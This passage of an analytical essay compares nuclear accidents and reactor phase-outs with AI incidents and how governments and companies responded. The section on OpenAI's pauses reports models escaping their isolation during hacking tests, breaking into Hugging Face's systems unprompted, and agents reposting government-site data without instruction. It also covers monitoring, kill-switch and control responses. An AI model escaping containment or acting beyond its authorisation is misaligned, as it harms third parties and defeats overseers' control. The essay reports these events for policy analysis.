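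| Belgium | January 2003, phase-out law | May 2025, repeal | 22 years | State ownership, new reactors |
| Italy | July 1990, order to close the last plants | September 2026, vote for an enabling law | 36 years | Licensing rules, sites and reactors |
| Germany | August 2011, phase-out law | No reversal | | Restarts, which the government rejects |

### Japan's slow restart

Japan's reactors shut down after Fukushima without any law closing them. Before the accident the country had 54, which produced more than a quarter of its electricity. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom its owner asked the local governor and mayor to agree before restarting it. After March 2011 these officials rarely agreed. The reactors stopped one by one as their inspections fell due, and the last shut in May 2012. Two at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then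 Japan had no nuclear electricity for almost two years.

Japan's old nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) took over. Reactors could restart only after meeting its July 2013 standards, which required owners to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and for a long loss of power.

Japan's government changed its policy much faster than the country's reactors restarted. In September 2012 the government said it wanted to end nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later, and the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, dropped the goal. The first reactor to meet the new standards, Sendai 1, still didn't restart until August 2015. In March 2016 a district court stopped Takahama 3 less than two months after its restart, and a higher court took a year to overrule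 it.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity, belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO applied to restart two of its reactors in September 2013, and the NRA approved their design in December 2017. From 2021 to the end of 2023, the NRA barred the company from moving fuel at the plant because of security lapses. The governor consented in November 2025, and TEPCO restarted one of the two reactors in January 2026, more than twelve years after applying.

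That brought the number of reactors restarted since the accident to 15, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) on Nippon.com. Fewer may be running on any given day because reactors stop for inspections. Owners have permanently closed 21 of the original 54, leaving 18 that could in theory return. Japan's reactors produced 101 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a little over a third of the 2010 level. The consultancy GlobalData expects only 123 TWh by 2035, according to Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026).

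Japan's government now wants new reactors too. In June 2026 the economy ministry proposed replacing up to five ageing reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026). The government then decided to include a target of two to five reactors by the 2040s in its policy guidelines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan aims to rebuild 2-5 nuclear reactors by 2040s* (2026). The target does not oblige anyone to build. *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Japan's power companies have reacted cautiously.

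### What the shutdown cost Japan

After Japan shut down its reactors, power companies burned imported fossil fuels in place of nuclear fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how much less electricity people used as a result, and how many more died in very cold weather because they heated their homes less. It attributes 1,280 deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. About 28 per cent of the population lives in those cities, so the national total would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere reacted in the same way.

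The radiation from Fukushima has caused no documented deaths among residents, so on this estimate the shutdown was far more deadly. The estimate is quite uncertain, because the government was also urging people to save electricity, and some would have turned down their heating whatever the price. Imported fuel was also expensive in those years, partly because the yen fell. Comparing regions that relied on nuclear power to different degrees helps separate the effect of the shutdown from those of fuel prices and the exchange rate, which affected the whole country. It helps less with the appeals to save electricity, which were probably strongest where the shortages were worst.

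However, the estimate leaves out deaths from air pollution, which make up most of the estimated cost of Germany's closures. After a tsunami had overwhelmed one plant's defences, it was reasonable to stop others with similar weaknesses and check them. The avoidable deaths are therefore those from the additional years that reviews, local politics and lawsuits took, and the study does not count these separately.

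### Belgium repealed its phase-out but kept closing reactors

In January 2003, Belgium's governing coalition, which included the Greens, passed a law to close all seven of the country's reactors after 40 years of operation and to ban new ones. No accident had prompted the phase-out. Later governments gave the three oldest reactors another ten years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government negotiated with the owner, Electrabel, and its French parent, Engie, to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. In May 2025, parliament repealed the 2003 law by a large majority.

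Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out too late to keep most of its reactors open. One closed in 2022, another in early 2023, and a third in February 2025. Tihange 1 and Doel 2 closed in the second half of 2025, after parliament had repealed the phase-out. Only Doel 4 and Tihange 3 still run. The government wants to operate them until 2045 and to add new nuclear capacity, but so far it has only announced these plans.

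The government also wants to own the reactors, and in April 2026 it began talks with Engie about buying all seven, including the closed ones, and taking on their staff and the obligation to dismantle them. The two sides have missed two deadlines and set a third for 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). They disagree mainly about the price. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reported in October that the prime minister has draft laws ready to force a sale if the talks fail.

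### Italy has a law but no sites

On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law on nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51. The lower house had passed it in June by 155 to 86. The government's bill took almost a year to get through parliament.

The law gives the government 12 months to write the rules on licensing, safety, waste and the choice of sites, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). It does not authorise any reactor or choose any site. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised to finish the rules by the end of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl nucleare*. He has also said the first plants could open in 2033 or 2034, which looks very optimistic. Much of the government's plan depends on small modular reactors, which factories would make in sections and ship to the site.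 The French company Nuward, which wants to supply them, hopes to have its first one in Italy by 2035 but does not expect to start building any until 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

Difficulty finding sites delayed Italy's nuclear programme for more than a decade before Chernobyl, and it could easily do so again. The new law requires the authorities to consult local people and offers compensation to areas that host a plant, much like the payments 80 per cent of voters chose to abolish in 1987. Italy has not yet found a place for its existing nuclear waste, because none of the areas the authorities consider suitable has agreed to take it. Supporters have some grounds for thinking that this time will be different. Zampano (2026) reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* that concern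 about imported energy has grown since Russia invaded Ukraine, and that the government expects data centres and electric heating to raise demand. But Italy also passed a law for new reactors in 2009, and abandoned it two years later with no reactor under construction.

### Germany regrets the exit but has kept it

German opinion has changed greatly since 2011, when about nine in ten people supported the phase-out. In a 2025 survey cited by BFNA, the Bertelsmann Foundation's American arm, 55 per cent wanted nuclear power back and 36 per cent did not. Chancellor Friedrich Merz considers the exit a strategic mistake, but in March 2026 he called the decision "irreversible", according to *Germany's phase out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). His energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called it a "huge mistake", according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear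 phase-out 'huge mistake'*. The environment minister, Carsten Schneider, disagrees with both, saying in the Bundesumweltministerium's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026) that the exit made Germany much safer and that small reactors have been expected for decades without becoming a realistic option. Experts in Reiche's own ministry apparently also doubt that small reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026).

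In June 2026 a group of former plant managers urged the German government to restart the country's closed reactors. They relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concludes that up to 14 could run again if dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. The study claims that restarts would attract investors even without subsidies. But the managers' letter says the companies that own the plants have no interest in running them under current conditions, although other investors might if parliament changed the law (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

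Reiche says companies do not trust any pro-nuclear decision to last beyond the next election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*. They have good reason, because the 2010 extension of the reactors' lives lasted only eight months.

Demolition is making a restart more expensive each year. All the German reactors are being dismantled, and their owners are legally required to continue. According to the study, even plants in an advanced state of dismantling could return. That may be technically true, but someone would have to make each removed component again. Serrao (2026) visited the closed Emsland plant in April and, in *Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, is less convinced than the country's leaders that the exit is final.

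Germany has kept part of its nuclear industry. The phase-out law never applied to the uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, which belongs to Urenco. The British and Dutch states own Urenco together with the German power companies RWE and E.ON. *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (taz, 2026) reports that the two power companies no longer need its fuel and that the German government now wants a stake. The article suggests that the government is partly interested in military uses, so its interest is weak evidence that Germany will bring back nuclear electricity.

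### A customer for Three Mile Island

The United States never banned nuclear power, so it had no national policy to reverse. Its best-known restart is at Three Mile Island. The plant's undamaged first reactor was already shut for refuelling when the accident happened in 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept it closed until October 1985. It then ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because the reactor could not compete with cheap natural gas.

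Five years later the owner, Constellation, signed a 20-year contract to sell the reactor's electricity to Microsoft, which needed power for its data centres. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and planned to spend $1.6 billion restoring its turbine, generator, transformer, and cooling and control systems. The company first aimed to reopen the plant in 2028 and later moved the date up to 2027. In November 2025 the Department of Energy agreed to lend Constellation $1 billion.

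Microsoft's contract guarantees a buyer for 20 years, whatever happens in politics or the electricity market. German reactor owners have no comparable guarantee. The reactor had also been closed for only five years when the companies signed, and its main equipment was still in place. The owners of two other closed American plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, also decided to restart them. Very few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart, so data centre companies that want much more nuclear power will need new reactors.

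That has added to the pressure to license reactors faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, citing AI's electricity needs as one reason to expand nuclear power. In the 1970s, a construction permit alone took nearly twice as long. Many of the NRC's limits rest on the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry a proportionate risk, and Trump also told the agency to reconsider that assumption.

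In *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that governments are using a supposed AI race to justify weakening nuclear safety standards that took decades to develop. It also opposes plans by technology and nuclear companies to use AI to draft licensing documents. It argues that much of the value of a licence application comes from engineers working through what could go wrong, which a company may skip if it generates the paperwork automatically.

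Benson found that reactors with longer reviews had slightly fewer safety incidents, which gives this concern some support, although it is only a correlation. A deadline could be harmless if the NRC had enough staff to meet it and could still refuse a poor application. It would be more dangerous if the NRC approved designs it had not finished checking. The NRC also plans to cut back its inspections of running plants.

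### Vogtle and the price of starting again

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show how hard it is to resume building after a long halt. When regulators licensed them in February 2012, the owners expected to spend about $14 billion and open them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened seven years late, in July 2023 and April 2024, and cost more than $35 billion. That is nearly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity, about eight times the planned cost per kilowatt of restarting the reactor at Three Mile Island.

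The overrun came during construction, after the NRC had spent almost four years reviewing the application, so slow licensing does not explain it. An 18-month deadline for the review would have let the owners start sooner, but they would have run into the same problems.

The long halt explains some of those problems. Few American reactors had started construction since the late 1970s, so most of the engineers and managers who had built the last generation had retired. Suppliers had left the business too. By the industry's count, American companies held about 900 certificates to make nuclear-grade parts in 1980 and about 200 by the late 2000s. The reactor vessels came from South Korea. A new factory in Louisiana, with little experience of nuclear work, delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and had taken on much of the financial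 risk, went bankrupt in March 2017. A few months later, the owners of two reactors of the same design in South Carolina abandoned the project after spending about $9 billion.

However, the same design was also very late in China, which had not stopped building reactors. The first one, Sanmen 1, took almost nine and a half years from first concrete to commercial operation, and Vogtle 3 took a little over ten. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, and builders in both countries had to wait for changes and redo work. The comparison makes Vogtle look slightly better than it should, because its builders started four years later and could have learned from the Chinese project. But it suggests that an unfinished new design would have caused long delays even without the halt.

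It is also hard to blame the halt for all the delays and extra costs at Vogtle. The plant's first two reactors opened in 1987 and 1989, when American companies had plenty of recent experience, yet their cost rose from an estimated $660 million to $8.87 billion. High inflation and interest rates explain only part of that increase. In France, builders began the Flamanville reactor in 2007, 16 years after starting the previous one. It took 17 years to connect to the grid, although the French pause had been about half as long as the American one. If lost experience were the main cause of delay, Vogtle's new reactors would probably have taken longer than Flamanville, but they did not.

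The halt probably explains less than half of Vogtle's overrun, and more of the extra cost than of the extra time. Chinese builders, who had experienced crews, domestic suppliers and lower wages, spent far less but took nearly as long. Three Mile Island accounts for only a small part of the halt's share of the overrun, because American orders had nearly stopped before the accident.

A country that regains experience in building reactors can quickly lose it again. The Vogtle project employed about 9,000 workers at its peak and built two reactors of the same design. When the second opened in 2024, no other American company was ready to hire those workers to build a third.

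## What have AI incidents changed so far?

AI incidents have done far less harm than Chernobyl, but some have ended a company's programme, led to new laws or stopped work at a leading developer. The lasting changes have each affected one company or one use of AI. Efforts to regulate the most capable models in general, or to slow their development, have been brief or are unfinished.

| Incident | Harm | Main response | Reach | Did it last? |
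|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, March 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Uber stopped road tests, and Arizona suspended its permission | One company | Uber resumed after nine months, then sold the business in 2020 |
| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | One pedestrian badly injured | California suspended Cruise's permits | One company | Yes, the robotaxi service never recovered |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, winter 2025–26 | Up to millions of images of real people | EU ban on "nudification" apps | One use | Yes, in force since 2 December 2026 |
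| Suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, 2024–25 | Several deaths | State laws on companion chatbots | One use | Yes |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unauthorised access to a company's systems | Two-week pause, closer monitoring | One company | The pause ended, the monitoring was meant to stay |
| OpenAI research model reached the internet, September 2026 | No known loss of private data | 11-day pause, training without live internet access | One company | The pause ended, the internet rule remains |
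| Advances in codebreaking, 2026 | None | US request to pause the research | One research topic | Not yet known |

### Self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

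Uber stopped all its road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused their tests, but the crash delayed the industry only briefly. That December, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, including Tempe, where the crash happened.

Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020, but the crash was probably not the main reason. The division was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut Uber's income. Its technology was also well behind Waymo's. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

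The crash probably did more to change public opinion. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent soon after the crash, and was 71 per cent a year later. The Uber crash was not the only reason for the rise, because a Tesla using driver assistance was also in a fatal crash in March 2018. A bill to allow many more self-driving cars passed the House in 2017 but failed in the Senate at the end of 2018. Some senators had objected to it before Herzberg's death, so the crash at most strengthened their case.

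Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), had a less deadly accident but faced worse consequences. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not make the dragging clear when it first briefed the authorities. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

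GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM might have given up even without the accident, because Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable crash. But Cruise faced such strong competition partly because it had lost a year. Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025.

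California licenses each robotaxi operator separately, so it could suspend Cruise after its accident without stopping Waymo. Cruise's lack of candour also gave the state a reason to act that did not apply to Waymo. By contrast, the NRC's licensing pause after Three Mile Island held up every company with a reactor waiting to open. A robotaxi accident that exposed a fault common to all operators might affect them all in the same way, but neither of these crashes tested that.

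### Nudification apps and companion chatbots

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but restored access within weeks, after X added restrictions.

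The scandal had a more lasting effect in the European Union. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly to simplify and delay its rules. The proposal did not ban nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In March 2026, after the Grok scandal, both the European Parliament and the member states added a ban, which has applied since 2 December.

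Demand for such laws predated the Grok scandal. Fake nudes of schoolgirls had caused outrage in Spain and the United States in 2023, and the British government had announced plans to ban nudification tools shortly before the scandal. The EU would probably have acted eventually, but without the scandal this amendment would probably not have covered the apps. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by at least a year. The scandal therefore led to a ban on one use of AI while the EU was delaying rules for many others.

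American laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, followed individual deaths more directly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Three months later a California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. The bill became law that October and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. New York had passed a similar law in May 2025, and other states, including Washington, followed in 2026.

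California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this one. It would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether, and he thought it was too broad. The companies also changed their products. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, and OpenAI introduced parental controls.

These scandals had identifiable victims and involved a use of AI that lawmakers could define. Few businesses depend on nudification, and reminding children that a chatbot is not a person takes little effort, so there was less opposition than there would be to limits on AI in general. Lawmakers made a similar choice when they responded to nuclear accidents by adding safety rules and leaving the reactors running.

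### OpenAI's two pauses

The most serious known incident at a frontier developer happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

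OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's concern to both the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. The break-in therefore cannot account for the whole slowdown. OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff must stop the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

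The incident did not keep Astra from the public for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also set out stronger safeguards for the model's release, and an Astra model was publicly available by November.

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The public first heard of the pause alongside other incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents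 had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. The NRC's pause lasted about ten months. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart, whereas reactor owners had to wait for a regulator.

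The changes OpenAI made to its working methods have outlasted the pauses. In October it ended live internet access during frontier training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The paper admits that OpenAI cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those for nuclear power. OpenAI's changes resemble the new procedures and training that reactor operators adopted after 1979, but the company could still reverse them without breaking any law.

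### Congress and the White House

Within days of learning about the Hugging Face incident, a Republican and a Democrat in the House responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

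In September, leading senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill of their own. People close to the talks said that the main motive was the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, another leading developer, over fears about AI (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). An insider's warning may therefore have done as much as the incident to move the Senate. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 1 October, the local newspaper The Alexandria Brief reported that a Republican objection had blocked another safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

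Competition with China was one obstacle to slowing AI development. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to stop its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless.

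President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported, though Trump had agreed that week with China's president to share information on AI dangers. Countries deciding whether to stop building reactors never faced quite the same rivalry. They might pay more for electricity if they stopped, but they did not expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage from its own reactors.

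The proposals have since become stronger. By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One would also require a licence before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two of them as the most comprehensive so far. None had become law, so it is too early to count them as a lasting response. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

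According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposed licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration had started restricting models before the Hugging Face incident, so the summer's accidents cannot explain why it began, though they may have encouraged it to go further. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled access to both. The government has not published the order, but Anthropic said the order cited national security, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, DW reported. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved partners.

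### The request to stop cryptography research

The government's most unusual intervention came after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government secrets, during 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken widely used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

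The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. One fear was that China might steal the results. On 5 December the companies announced that they had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. They said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

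The request covered one line of research and left the companies free to develop models for everything else. But those models may still get better at codebreaking, because an AI that improves at mathematics in general will probably improve at codebreaking too. A pause on cryptography research could keep a particular method secret for a while, but it would do much less to stop the ability from spreading.

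The discovery has had a clearer effect on encryption than on AI. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move immediately to newer methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic moved their switch up to the first half of 2027. The switch is hard to reverse and protects against anyone who makes the same discovery. The research pause, if there is one, depends on an informal request that the public learned about only through leaks. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the NSA has also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that report is correct, the government may have slowed AI more than the public record suggests, and outsiders cannot tell which models it stopped or for how long.

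## Could one frontier AI incident redirect the whole technology?

AI incidents have so far changed single companies and single uses of AI, but they were all small compared with what many people in the industry expect. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are preparing for voters and politicians to turn on them after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many insiders told Curi in October that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

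### The case that it could

In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its competitors. It cited a statistical link between Three Mile Island and a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and said countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

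These figures are poor estimates of what the accidents caused. Construction starts had been falling since 1977, and Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island had almost no average effect across countries. CNAS also attributes the closure of all 17 German reactors to Fukushima, although the 2002 law would have closed them too.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares the risk to the Hindenburg, a German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. He said airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment, according to Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he called such a moment "very plausible" because companies face unbearable commercial pressure to release a promising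 technology before testing it rigorously.

Airships were unusually easy to abandon, however. Britain had already given them up after the R101 crashed in 1930, and Germany had only two in passenger service. The fire ended a small industry that was about to lose its customers to aeroplanes, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939.

Trout explains that an incident at one developer could hurt the rest because they share a reputation, which an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage. Each developer pays the full cost of its own spending on disaster prevention, while its rivals get much of the benefit, so each tends to spend too little. Competition pushes companies to fix common faults, such as chatbots that invent facts, because customers notice them, but customers rarely reward a company for preventing a disaster that has never happened. Trout also suggests that one or more major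 disasters could turn the AI boom into a bust.

This argument supports the claim that an incident is likely better than the claim that one would bring down the whole industry. Waymo kept growing after the accident involving Cruise, a competing robotaxi company. The damage from an AI incident would probably spread furthest if investigators found a fault that every developer's models shared, or if the public could not tell the developers apart.

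Three Mile Island also shows that an accident can change opinion quickly even when it kills no one and people don't understand the technology. In a New York Times poll, 36 per cent believed the accident would cause an explosion with a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce. An AI warning shot, an accident that does visible harm short of catastrophe, could be just as frightening and confusing. AI companies have less goodwill to lose than the nuclear industry had. Only 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll cited in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), whereas about 60 per cent had supported new nuclear plants before Three Mile Island.

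But the reaction to one nuclear accident is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI incident. Many people may find a rogue AI harder to take seriously than a meltdown. American politics is more partisan than in 1979, so the response could split along party lines. AI companies can also afford to fight new laws harder than the nuclear industry could. Alarm also fades, as it did when support for new reactors largely recovered by August 1979, although that support later fell again. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counts at least one wave of public concern about AI safety a year since 2023.

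### Why AI would be harder to stop

A power reactor makes electricity, which other power stations can also supply. AI is a general-purpose technology with more than a billion users, who use it to write software, translate documents and look for medical advice. If an AI system crashed a stock exchange, few of them would see a reason to stop using it. A government could restrict the use that caused the harm, as the European Union did with nudification apps.

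Open-weight models also cannot be withdrawn, because anyone can download one and keep a copy, whatever its developer or a government later decides. A developer can switch off a closed model because it controls the servers the model runs on. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

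Kapoor and colleagues want society to become better at withstanding AI's harms, which they call the most neglected defence. They also argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. If they are right, an incident could slow those effects considerably without stopping any developer, for example by making banks and hospitals take longer to trust AI.

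Governments that fear a rival will be reluctant to stop developing AI. In Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025), Vice President JD Vance says he does not know whether the government could intervene against an out-of-control AI, because China might continue while the United States paused. In September 2026, after weeks of alarm about AI safety, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

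The money already committed is another obstacle. The largest American technology companies planned a record $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Curi reports that the developers' planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down after a disaster, but then to find that slowing construction could badly hurt a fragile economy. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a crisis, as it did in 2008 and during the pandemic. In both cases the government spent heavily to keep companies in business, so neither suggests that a crisis would end the AI boom. Trout calls the expectation of such a rescue "charity hazard", because it gives a company less reason to be careful.

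An AI attack might even increase demand for AI, whereas a meltdown created no need for more reactors to deal with the radiation. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think that only AI can defend against harmful uses of the open models already in circulation.

### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers many of these differences in a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of the works concern weapons, arms races or international agreements, and a smaller, newer group concerns safety regulation. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, that software is hard to detect, and that AI is developing unusually fast. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Countries also disagree about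 the danger from AI much more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of policies that failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals. We can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

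This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think of policies, but a much weaker one of using it to make predictions. If someone expects an incident to stop AI because Three Mile Island stopped reactors, every difference between the two technologies that affects how easily they can be stopped weakens the forecast. Hatz also notes that researchers often have a single case and can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The nuclear evidence is slightly better, because dozens of countries reacted to the same three accidents.

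One difference, that AI is software, is also smaller than it looks, because developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run the best models. Several of the works Hatz reviews treat chips as a rough equivalent of uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. The data centres that house the chips are the part of AI most like a nuclear plant.

### Does AI meet the conditions that redirected nuclear programmes?

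Five conditions often held where an accident changed a country's nuclear programme. AI meets some of them much better than others.

**Economic trouble.** American reactor orders had almost stopped before Three Mile Island, while spending on AI is at a record high. AI does not meet this condition, but that could change faster than it did for nuclear power. A finished reactor can earn money for decades, but an AI developer has to keep buying chips and training new models to stay competitive. If a disaster frightened investors, AI development could slow within a year or two, sooner than in nuclear power, where reactors connected to the grid long after they were ordered.

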